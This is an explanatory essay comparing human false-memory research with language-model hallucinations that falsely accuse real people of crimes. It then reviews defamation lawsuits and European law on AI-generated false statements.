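Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) is the classic source for the idea of a schema. Bartlett had English readers retell "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, after intervals ranging from 15 minutes to years. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. They changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing, and often left out the ghosts or explained them rationally.

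Bartlett mostly presented examples instead of scores and tested people at irregular intervals. Bergman and Roediger repeated the experiment more systematically in 1999, with retellings after 15 minutes, a week and six months. They found the same pattern, with participants distorting a growing share of what they still recalled.

William Brewer and James Treyens tested people's memory of a room in 1981. Participants waited for about 35 seconds in what they thought was a graduate student's office, and were then asked what was in it. Of the 30 who wrote a description, 29 mentioned the desk and only eight mentioned a skull. Nine remembered books, although the room had none.

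The books resemble the extra names that chatbots added when asked who wrote a medical paper with a single author. In both cases, the false detail is one that things of that kind usually have.

### A real memory from the wrong source

*Source monitoring* is working out where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, who set out the theory in a 1993 review, argue that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, rather than reading it from a label. A memory with plenty of sights, sounds and surroundings probably came from experience, while one that includes a record of mental effort probably came from imagination. The inference can fail when something imagined is unusually vivid, or when someone judges in a hurry.

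In 1975 a woman in Australia wrongly identified the psychologist Donald Thomson as the man who had raped her. Thomson, who studied eyewitness memory, was on live television at the time of the attack, and she had been watching the programme just before it happened. She remembered his face accurately but connected it with the wrong event. Psychologists call this kind of mistake *unconscious transference*.

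Ross, Ceci and colleagues reproduced it in 1994 with a film of a robbery. Participants who had also seen an innocent bystander in the film were nearly three times as likely to identify him as the robber as those who had not. Many had concluded that the bystander and the robber were the same man. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants before the identification that the two men were different people.

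So at least some of this transference involves a mistaken belief about identity. That makes it more like Bing's false summary about Jeffery Battle, which merged two men into one, than like a simple association between a face and a crime.

### Speakers who acquire the traits they describe

Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as a criminal. The human error that most resembles this is *spontaneous trait transference*, in which people tend to attribute to a speaker the traits that the speaker describes in someone else. In a typical experiment, participants see a photograph of a speaker with the speaker's description of an acquaintance's cruel behaviour. They later judge the speaker to be somewhat cruel.

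These associations persist over time. They also appear when participants have no logical reason to draw any conclusion about the speaker, which suggests that presenting the person and the trait together is enough. Researchers are still studying the explanation, and *Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (2025) tests what the effect depends on. Most research on impressions uses strangers, but Mae, Carlston and Skowronski (1999) point out in *Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators* that people usually know something about those they communicate with.

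Trait transference is a striking parallel, but it involves traits rather than events. Someone who reads many of a court reporter's articles might come to think of him as slightly harsher, but would hardly come to believe that he had confessed in court and gone to prison. Trait transference can explain why a person and a crime become linked in the mind, but a further step would have to turn that link into a story.

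### Innocent names "remembered" as criminals'

Banaji and Bhaskar (2000), in *Implicit Stereotypes and Memory*, describe experiments in which familiarity and stereotypes led people to make false judgments about names.

Some of this work built on an experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues. Participants read a list of names and later had to decide which names in a longer list were famous. They were twice as likely to mistake an unknown name for a famous one if it had been on the first list. They recognised the name but confused recent exposure with fame.

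In four further experiments, Banaji and Anthony Greenwald found that participants made this false fame error more often with men's names than with women's. There was no difference for names they had not seen before, so the stereotype had an effect only when a name already seemed familiar. A statistical analysis showed that participants required less evidence of fame for a man's name.

The experiments on crime used men's names that sounded either Black or White to American participants. The researchers suggested that some of the names belonged to criminals and might seem familiar from the media, though none of them belonged to criminals. Across five experiments, the names that participants "remembered" as those of criminals included 1.7 times as many Black names as White names.

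In one version, the bias remained even though the researchers told participants that racist people identify more Black names and asked them not to use race. In another experiment, participants who received a similar warning and could work at their own pace picked Black and White names equally often. Those who received it but believed they had only a minute still picked more Black names. Without the warning, extra time made no difference.

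Whether these participants had false memories is debatable. Banaji and Bhaskar believe that participants mistook their judgments for memories, but the participants had never studied a list of criminals. They had to pick criminals from a list that contained none, so many of their answers may have been guesses. In *Forgotten Racial Equality*, Levinson applies research on stereotypes and false memory to the law, arguing that people misremember legal facts in racially stereotyped ways.

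The experiments are very relevant to language models as evidence about guessing. The instructions falsely implied that there were criminals to find, much as the question "What was X convicted of?" implies a conviction. Participants then relied on what a name suggested about a group, much as the models trained on made-up biographies guessed birthplaces from surnames. The false-fame results also resemble the entity-recognition errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name was enough to switch off a refusal.

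### Language models and the same word lists

If language models had false memories of the human kind, the DRM task should produce them. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave six open models 12 word lists in the opening message of a conversation. Each of the next 168 messages presented one word, and the model had to answer with one letter if the word had been on a list and another if it had not. The study repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt.

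| Model | Errors on unrelated new words | Errors on lures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People falsely recognise about 70% of the lures from these lists, far more than even the smaller models did. Qwen2 7B made the most errors, but it did no worse on lures than on unrelated words, so it was bad at the task in general and not especially vulnerable to association. Only the smaller Gemma and Llama models showed a clear DRM effect, while the larger models showed almost none.

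*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a similar test on GPT-4.1, with 120 words from eight lists. The model recognised every studied word, even after a series of arithmetic problems. It wrongly accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other new words. Two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, rejected every lure.

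Cao and colleagues exaggerate the similarity when they call the GPT-4.1 result highly consistent with the human effect. The model's error rate was about six percentage points higher for lures than for non-lure words, while the difference was at least 56 points in Roediger and McDermott's participants. The two open models showed no effect.

These tests also give the models a large advantage, because the lists stay in the prompt and the model can still read the exact words when it answers. A person who could see the list while answering would also score nearly perfectly.

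### Familiar parts in a false combination

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer to an associated-event error. It used the *fan effect*, in which the more facts people have learned about something, the harder they find it to retrieve any one of them. An item's *fan* is the number of facts that include it.

The researchers gave the model hundreds of statements that placed invented objects in invented locations. Then they asked it about pairs from the list and about recombined pairs, in which the object and the location had both appeared but not together. Each item belonged to one to 20 pairs. The model judged 9,800 pairs across five repetitions with new materials.

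The model accepted 97.0% of the real pairs when each item had one partner and 98.8% when each had 20. Over the same range, the share of false combinations it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The model still recognized the true pairs but became much worse at rejecting false ones made of familiar parts.

The researchers also measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. For a pair q, the score is

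a(q) = log [ P(old | q) / P(new | q) ]

A positive score means that the model classified the pair as one it had studied. The average score for false pairs rose from about −4.7 to 0. If the scores use natural logarithms, −4.7 corresponds to a probability of about 1% that the model would accept the pair, and 0 corresponds to 50%.

False acceptances also increased as the conversation grew longer, from 12.7% near the start of the test to 64.9% near the end. This increase can't account for the effect of the fan, because the researchers mixed the pairs in random order.

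A court reporter who has covered 20 trials has a large fan because his name appears with many crimes, courts and defendants. A false combination of these would contain only familiar parts. If the result carries over to facts in a model's parameters, his long career would make such errors more likely even if the model had learned all his articles correctly. But the experiment tested pairs in a prompt and involved no roles, so it shows that models can confuse which things go together, but not that they confuse who did what.

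### A false-memory rate in an embedding model

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, ran the test without generating any text. They used an *embedding model*, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a program can search for texts with similar meanings. They encoded the 24 DRM lists and their lures, and counted a lure as "remembered" if its similarity to the list was above a threshold.

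At a threshold of 0.82, the system accepted none of the unrelated words but 58.3% of the lures. The researchers compare this with a human rate of about 55% and conclude that false memories are already present in the geometry of meaning.

The close match is less impressive than it looks. The human figure of 55% comes from free recall, in which people produce the words themselves. The machine was tested on recognition, where Roediger and McDermott found human rates of 72% to 81%. The machine's rate also depends on the threshold. Barman and colleagues reasonably chose one that excluded all unrelated words, but human participants accepted some unrelated words. The machine accepted only 14 of 24 lures (58.3%), so one more or one fewer would change its rate by about four percentage points.

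In the group's other study, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), a second embedding model, MiniLM, accepted only 20.8% of the lures. So the resemblance to people doesn't extend to every system that organises words by meaning. But both models erred in the same direction, accepting some lures and no unrelated words.

### Can a memory organised by meaning avoid this?

*The Price of Meaning* argues that false recognition is unavoidable in a large class of memory systems. These systems place each item in a space of meanings, score how well it fits a query, and accept it if the score exceeds a threshold.

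Let τ be the threshold, and suppose that every studied word passes it by at least a margin m. Suppose also that the lure lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words. The average must score at least τ + m because each of the words does. If the score is a cosine or similar measure, moving a distance δ lowers it by at most δ. Therefore

score of the lure ≥ τ + m − δ

If δ is smaller than m, the system must accept the lure. For example, if the threshold is 0.80, every studied word scores at least 0.86, and the lure is 0.04 from their average, then the lure scores at least 0.82 and the system accepts it. If δ is zero, no threshold can accept all the studied words and reject the lure.

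The proof is sound, but its conditions can't all have held in the DRM test. Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures. If that were true at the threshold used in the test, the system would have accepted every lure, but it rejected 10. The margins must therefore come from a lower threshold, or else some of the studied words failed the test too. The theorem shows that these systems trade off accepting studied words against rejecting lures, but it doesn't predict how often people have false memories.

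The theorem also excludes systems that keep an exact record or have a separate way to check an item. The language model Qwen2.5-7B rejected every lure when it had the list in its prompt. A keyword search also rejected every lure, but it agreed with a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries, so it would often miss a relevant text with different wording.

Barman and colleagues suggest that people, who can also reason, still accept the lures because they have no exact transcript of what they studied and don't automatically make the effort to check where a memory came from. This is plausible, and it fits Banaji and Bhaskar's experiment, in which participants avoided the racial bias only when they had both a warning and enough time.

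To look for interference in a model's parameters, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the PopQA questions without any documents. Accuracy fell from 100% for questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences in a Wikipedia collection to 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. The drop is not strong evidence of interference from similar facts, because the groups may also have differed in the popularity of their subjects and the difficulty of their questions. The perfect score in the first group suggests that it contained very few questions, since much larger models have got most PopQA questions wrong.

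The researchers disclose financial interests in a company, Dynamis Labs. These interests are a reason to want independent tests of the broader claim that every useful memory system has this problem, though they don't justify rejecting a proof.

### Does the analogy hold?

The case for treating associated-event errors as a kind of false memory can be put as an argument with three premises:

- People and language models both store information by meaning, so related items interfere with each other.
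- Both fill gaps with what usually happens.
- Both lose track of where information came from.
- Therefore, a model's false claim about a person has the same kind of cause as a human false memory.

The idea that memories are stored by meaning partly applies to language models. Related words have similar representations, and the fan experiment shows that learning many related facts can make false combinations more acceptable. But a model with a text in its prompt also has the exact words, which is why the larger models are rarely fooled by the DRM lures. The analogy is more plausible for facts stored in the parameters, because a model usually has no transcript of them to check. The DRM tests on chatbots provide almost no evidence about those facts.

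The experiment suggested earlier, with fictional people, would be a better test because the prompt would contain no text for the model to check. If the model accused people who appeared in articles similar to those about the culprit more often than others, that would be a counterpart of the DRM effect in stored knowledge.

The comparison with human memory works best for gap-filling. An explanation based on schemas correctly predicts that the false details will be typical ones, whether a person is describing an office or a chatbot is listing authors. But it explains only the details added once an answer has begun. Whether a chatbot declines a question about a stranger or makes up a biography depends largely on fine-tuning.

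The claim about sources is the weakest. The woman who misidentified Thomson had seen him on television and had survived an attack, and she confused the two experiences. A language model has no experience of reading one article that it could later confuse with reading another. Pretraining normally keeps no separate record of which document changed which parameters, so the loss of such a record can't normally explain the model's errors.

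Models learn some facts about sources, because articles contain bylines and phrases such as "the prosecutor said". They can also drop these attributions when summarising a document in the prompt, as the news tools did when they turned a senator's opinion into an established fact. The result resembles a human source error, but the remedy is different. A developer can make a system keep the document and check the summary against it, which is impossible for an eyewitness's memory because there is no transcript of what the person saw.

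The conclusion would not strictly follow even if all three premises were true, because systems with similar weaknesses can fail through different mechanisms. The embedding models in the experiments, for example, measure similarity and don't write answers, so they can't build a false story in which one invented detail leads to the next, as a language model can. The human findings can help explain why a certain crime comes up with a certain name, but we would still need to explain how the model generates the sentence.

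The greatest difference is that human false memories concern particular episodes. Participants in the DRM task believe they saw or heard the lure a few minutes earlier. When ChatGPT generated the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had killed his children, it had no episode of witnessing or hearing about the crime to misremember. The output was closer to a false general belief or a story than to a mistaken recollection. If "memory" were broadened to include any stored information, "false memory" would mean little more than "error".

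### Hallucination, confabulation or false memory?

"False memory" is therefore a poor name for these errors. "Hallucination" isn't ideal either, because in people it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model writing a biography isn't perceiving anything. But it is the established term, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what went wrong.

Many researchers prefer the term "confabulation", which in medicine means producing a false account to fill a gap in memory, often after brain damage, without intending to deceive. The term fits a model that generates a life story for a person it has little information about, but it fits less well in cases of knowledge overshadowing, where the problem isn't missing information.

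Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that separates these cases. They restrict "hallucination" to false answers given without any expression of doubt, and then ask the same question in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing tokens. The new versions must not add any hints. The results determine the label:

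- If at least one version produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*.
- If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, it is a *confabulation*.
- If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an expression of uncertainty, it counts as *expressed uncertainty* and not as a hallucination.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" without applying their knowledge that it was Noah's ark.

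The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without web search. When they asked each question in ten different wordings and told the models to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they also allowed the models to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

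Seven methods for detecting hallucinations from signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Rewording the question may be enough when a model already has the right fact about someone, but a model without that fact needs a reliable source or a reason to abstain.

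But the test can't prove that a model knows something. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, which could be a lucky guess. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly has a 40% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten independent guesses. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a criminal record, random guessing would almost always produce at least one right answer. In the median case, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, so luck could account for some of these results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which versions of the question a researcher tries, and that trying more versions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

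Classifying a model's errors by how it answers reworded questions creates a problem for claims about people. Suppose a model falsely and confidently says that X, the court reporter, committed fraud, but replies "I'm not sure" when the question is reworded. If it never gives the right answer, the test labels the error as expressed uncertainty, although a user who asked only the first question saw only the false accusation. The label may help a developer choose a remedy, but it doesn't make the accusation harmless, and the accusation is still a hallucination under the broader definition.

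The word "confabulation" has a competing technical meaning. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, reserves it for answers whose embeddings lie outside the region of plausible answers to the question, such as an explanation of gene editing that describes protein folding. A separate category covers answers that use the right names, vocabulary and sentence structure but get the fact wrong, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

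Most associated-event errors would fall into that separate category, whatever Kim and colleagues' test showed about them. "X reported the fraud" and "X committed the fraud" are about the same person and subject, and differ by only one word. Marín predicts that a detector based only on the embeddings of the question and answer can't distinguish true statements from false ones in such cases, because embedding models are trained in a way that places similarly worded texts close together whether or not they are true. A system checking for false accusations would need to compare the claim with a source that states who did what.

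## Reputational harm and legal responsibility

An associated-event error can do more damage than a random one because it fits what people already know. If a chatbot falsely said that X, the invented court reporter, had won an Olympic medal for fencing, his neighbours would laugh, but if it said he had been to prison for fraud, some of them would remember seeing his name in stories about fraud trials.

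Readers are right to consider how plausible a claim is, but a model's false claims are often plausible for reasons that have nothing to do with their truth. The rule for updating a belief shows the problem:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(model makes the claim | it is true) / P(model makes the claim | it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that X has a fraud conviction. If he has one, the model mentions it half the time. If he doesn't, the model still falsely mentions one 2% of the time, because his name so often appears near the word "fraud". A mention is therefore 25 times as likely if he has a conviction as if he doesn't (0.5/0.02), so it should raise the reader's estimate from 1% to about 20%. But a reader who thinks the model invents convictions only 0.1% of the time will use a ratio of 500 and arrive at 83%. The 0.1% may be right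 for people whose names have no link to crime, so a reader can make this mistake even after checking the model carefully on other people.

OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. Reason's *Large Libel Models* quotes the warning, which comes from a passage about GPT-4.

True details make a false claim even harder to reject. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked in prison as an FBI informant against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews, machine-written summaries shown with search results, falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*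 (2026), the summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. If Keene's account is right, the system gave the informant the suspected killer's role. A reader who already knew that Keene had been in prison would have had less reason to doubt it.

### False claims that come back

A newspaper can correct an article once for all later readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so removing one false sentence doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right. The false answers about Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, returned about three days after Microsoft had stopped them from appearing.

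Keene says that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, alleging that the false claims continued until late September. One overview from June 2026 allegedly repeated a false claim he had first reported a year earlier, that he was serving life in a North Carolina prison. Others allegedly made new false claims, such as that he had dealt in guns. If so, Google may have corrected particular sentences without removing the underlying association between Keene and serious crime.

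Even news reports that clear someone of a crime could make the error worse, because a model can learn to associate the person's name with the crime without learning that the person was cleared.

### Do readers believe the claims, and what have people lost?

Most of the evidence that readers believe these claims comes from individual stories, nearly all told by people who are suing. Keene says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the false overviews. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges that a woman asked him whether a false report of assault allegations was true. According to him, another person said they believed he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which he denies in his complaint.

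The most detailed account of a loss comes from a man named Murray, who says that Google's AI falsely linked him to sex crimes. Spill's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* quotes a passage from his complaint, which no court has tested. In it, he alleges that clients left, contracts fell through and he might go bankrupt. He also says that his cleaners stopped coming after their mother heard the accusations, and that she called him a "sex offender" around town before he could explain. He alleges that many people refused to believe his denials because Google's answer contradicted them.

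Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, and four of its officers are suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to the complaint, as described in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of the websites cited by the overviews reported such a suit. A business can count cancelled contracts and ask customers why they left, but a person who isn't offered a job interview may never learn that the employer had asked a chatbot about them.

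In the only American case to have gone through the exchange of evidence, however, the radio host Mark Walters could not show that ChatGPT's false summary about him had harmed him. Fred Riehl, the journalist who received the summary, did not believe it. But Riehl already knew a good deal about the lawsuit ChatGPT was summarising, so his scepticism is weak evidence of how an employer or a neighbour would react.

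Researchers could get better evidence by showing people a biography of a fictional person with one false accusation added. Some readers would see an accusation that matched the person's work, and others would see one that didn't. If more readers believed the matching accusation, that would support the most important part of the argument about plausibility, which now rests on reasoning and anecdotes.

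### The elements of defamation

Defamation is the legal wrong of injuring someone's reputation with a false statement. The details vary between countries and between American states. Judge Meghan Adams, in her July 2026 opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, gives Delaware's five elements:

- The statement is defamatory in character.
- The defendant published it to a third party.
- It refers to the plaintiff.
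- The third party would understand that it is defamatory.
- It caused injury.

A plaintiff in the United States must also show some degree of fault. For a private person, this usually means *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Public figures must prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will.

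A law known as Section 230 gives websites a strong defence against liability for what other people post on them. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain that it doesn't protect AI-generated text, because the company's own system, not another person, produced the false sentence.

By June 2026, Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, 2026). The main ones are listed below.

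| Suit | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settlement in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Judge let most of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts |
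| Battle v. Microsoft | Federal court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | Two related suits filed by June 2026 |

None of these steps is a finding that a company defamed anyone. In *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Feiner reported in late 2025 that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Starbuck had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol attack. They settled before any ruling, so the case doesn't show who would have won. After the settlement, Starbuck advised Meta on AI bias.

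Microsoft's Bing falsely attributed another man's prison sentence to Jeffery Battle, the aviation teacher. A court might have had to decide how much care a company must take to tell people with similar names apart. Arbitration will probably leave that question unanswered, because arbitrators usually work in private and their decisions don't bind later courts.

### Would a reader take the output as fact?

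In most of these cases, the dispute is about whether a reasonable reader would take the output as a statement of fact, and nobody defends the output as true. Google, for example, doesn't contend that any of the 22 outputs in Starbuck's complaint is accurate.

In the Walters case, Judge Tracie Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's claims about Walters as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's warnings were among the reasons. Riehl had also accepted terms stating that the output might be wrong, had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, and had seen it respond that it couldn't provide the information he wanted. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the test allows the reasonable reader "time for reflection".

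That decision concerned a reader who had been warned more than most. Google relied on it in Keene's case, arguing that its overviews carry a notice that they may include mistakes and that users could check the linked page. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected the comparison. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants a fact and hasn't asked a chatbot to write something. A link to a source may make the summary more convincing, since most people won't open the page unless they doubt the answer.

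Durkin also could not consider the disclaimer at this stage. Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says no disclaimer appeared, so what users saw remains in dispute. Durkin let the claims about the life sentence proceed, but not a claim about the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene says this statement is also false, though he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy before the authorities expunged his conviction.

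Disclaimers are a weak defence in principle, too. Volokh points out that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it has a considerable risk of error. If someone says, "I may have this wrong, but X went to prison for fraud", the listener may still decide not to hire X. A specific warning such as "I found no record of a conviction" would be much more useful than a general notice, and would give the company a better case.

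The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A court ruled against him on registration but not on fraud, and he then settled without admitting the allegations. In lawsuits of his own, Grybniak alleges that AI output from Google and X falsely reported a court ruling that he had committed securities fraud. If he is right, the output described a real person, subject and lawsuit but presented the regulator's allegation as a court's finding, which is the attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues found in news tools.

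### Did anyone else see it?

A person who asks a chatbot about himself and finds a false accusation has not yet shown publication, because anyone else may not have received it. Bernklau and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer, would face this problem if they sued under American law, since both discovered the errors through their own questions. Because answers vary, they would have trouble proving that another user had received the same one.

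As part of his evidence, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't call the system a constant source of falsehoods and then ask the court to believe this number. Adams still accepted the number for now, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

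The number should carry almost no weight as evidence at a trial. A chatbot normally has no access to records of what other users received, so a precise total is the sort of thing it would invent. Its alleged admission that Google had deliberately biased it against Starbuck should carry just as little weight. Google's records would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

The two people who approached him are more useful witnesses, if he can find them. His lawyer told the court that identifying them might be a problem later. Delaware doesn't require him to show that they believed the output, which is another difference from the Walters case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters lost partly because he couldn't show that Riehl had believed ChatGPT's output.

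### Whose fault is a sentence nobody wrote?

Fault is the hardest element to apply to a language model. No one at OpenAI had read the false summary about Walters, or knew it would appear, before Riehl received it.

According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, the court ruled against Walters on three grounds, the second of which was fault. It found that he had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it showed that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about them. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court found this general knowledge insufficient because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

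The court treated Walters as a public figure, and Keene, as a limited public figure, must also prove actual malice. Moderate fame may put people at greater risk of false claims and can also subject them to the strictest legal test.

American courts make fault hard to prove because people who risked ruin with every mistake would keep quiet about true misconduct by the powerful. Similarly, a company liable for every false sentence might stop its chatbot from answering any question about a politician's criminal record, and users would lose the true answers along with the false ones. This is a good argument for protecting answers about public affairs, but a much weaker one for protecting a false murder story about a man with no public role, because the public loses almost nothing if the model declines to answer questions about him.

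### What changes after a complaint

Companies have a much weaker defence once someone has told them about an error. Starbuck says he alerted Google to false output from its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had corresponded with him allegedly wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. He then sent Google two written notices, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs in his suit date from 14 August or later.

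A public figure must link actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, and a letter received by somebody in a large company isn't enough. Google argues that Starbuck didn't say what the notices contained and sent them to its legal department instead of its engineers. Adams replied that the notices might have identified the same false statements and reached the right people, which is enough to let the case continue. If the notices were vague or concerned different statements, the argument from notice will be much weaker.

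Feiner reports that Google also argues Starbuck misused developer tools to induce the hallucinations. This could matter a great deal, because a leading question can make a model continue from a false premise. If Starbuck got the false accusations only by asking for them, an ordinary user might never have seen them. Four of the 22 outputs falsely placed him at the Capitol attack, which people readily connect with conservative activists. Most of the rest concerned invented sexual misconduct or other crimes with no obvious link to his work, so the prompts that produced them will be important evidence.

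### What the research implies about foreseeability

Experiments on the causes of these errors suggest that a developer can foresee the kind of error a model will make, but not the exact sentence it will produce. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about private individuals, and 1 answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation of crime. The developer should expect about 1,000 false accusations a year, but can't predict whom they will be about. If 10 people a year ask about one of these individuals, the chance that at least one of them gets a false accusation is only about 0.1%.

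Now suppose that X complains and sends the question that produced the false claim. An engineer repeats it 100 times, and the false accusation appears 30 times. If 10 more people ask the same question, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The developer no longer has only general knowledge that its model makes mistakes. It knows that a particular false statement about a particular man is very likely to reach someone. (These figures are also invented.)

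Actual malice concerns a particular statement, so knowing a model's general error rate doesn't easily satisfy that standard, but ignoring the result of the engineer's test might. Negligence concerns reasonable care. A company can be careless without knowing who will be harmed, just as a carmaker can be responsible for fitting bad brakes without knowing which driver will crash.

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on the cost of preventing the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

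B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the reduction. Suppose a check on criminal accusations costs $1 million a year and prevents 800 of the 1,000 false ones, each of which would do $5,000 of harm on average. It saves $4 million, so leaving it out looks negligent. But if the check also withholds 200,000 true answers worth $20 each to users, its burden rises to $5 million and the result reverses. Courts rarely use the formula so literally, but it shows why both sides need evidence about refusals as well as errors.

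Some findings would help plaintiffs. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that developers can make their models abstain much more often. Most of the tests they compete on reward guessing, so a plaintiff could argue that a company that trained its model to do well on them chose a higher rate of false claims in return for a better score.

Keene's case may be easier on this point than Holmen's. His complaint concerns overviews that cited a page, and software could have compared each accusation with that page before publication. Research on similar wording suggests that such a check would miss some errors, but a life sentence for three murders that appears nowhere in the source is an obvious discrepancy. In Holmen's case there was no page to compare, so a precaution would have had to rely on the model's signs of uncertainty, which are often unreliable.

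The research also has limits that favour the companies. Much of it used small or old models and artificial facts, so it doesn't establish how often a commercial product produced accusations in a given month, or that an available fix would have prevented a particular sentence. A plaintiff would need tests of the version of the product that people were using at the time.

### What counts as a loss?

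Walters also lost for lack of damage, according to Loeb & Loeb. Some states, including Delaware, recognise *defamation per se*, which means plaintiffs don't have to prove specific financial losses for the most serious kinds of false accusation. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply because it doesn't presume damage. Adams found that Starbuck's claim could proceed under either state's law, since Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says he fears an attack on his family by someone who believes the false accusations, and has already received death threats.

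His fear may be real but hard to attribute to Google, because a well-known activist has other enemies. Large claims for damages also aren't evidence of large losses. In the amended complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and what appears to be $250 million in another, without explaining the difference.

### A different answer in Munich

In a German case, Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The system had cited a law firm's warning about another company, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026). The case concerned companies, but a system could easily misapply an accurate source to a person in the same way.

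The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the information, ASIS International reports. A Munich court then issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the false claims. Search engines usually have some protection because they only direct users to other people's pages. The court refused to extend this protection to the overviews, which it regarded as Google's own words, according to Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026). Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

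German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction of this kind, so the publishers didn't have to prove what anyone at Google knew. That makes an injunction well suited to false claims that keep coming back. But it can't compensate someone for a job already lost, and its effect depends on whether the company can stop the false claim in every wording.

### The right to accurate data

People in Europe can also use data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. It also gives people the right to demand a correction without having to show that a third party saw the data or that the company knew the data were false. This suits a case like Holmen's, because he found the error before he knew whether anyone else had seen it.

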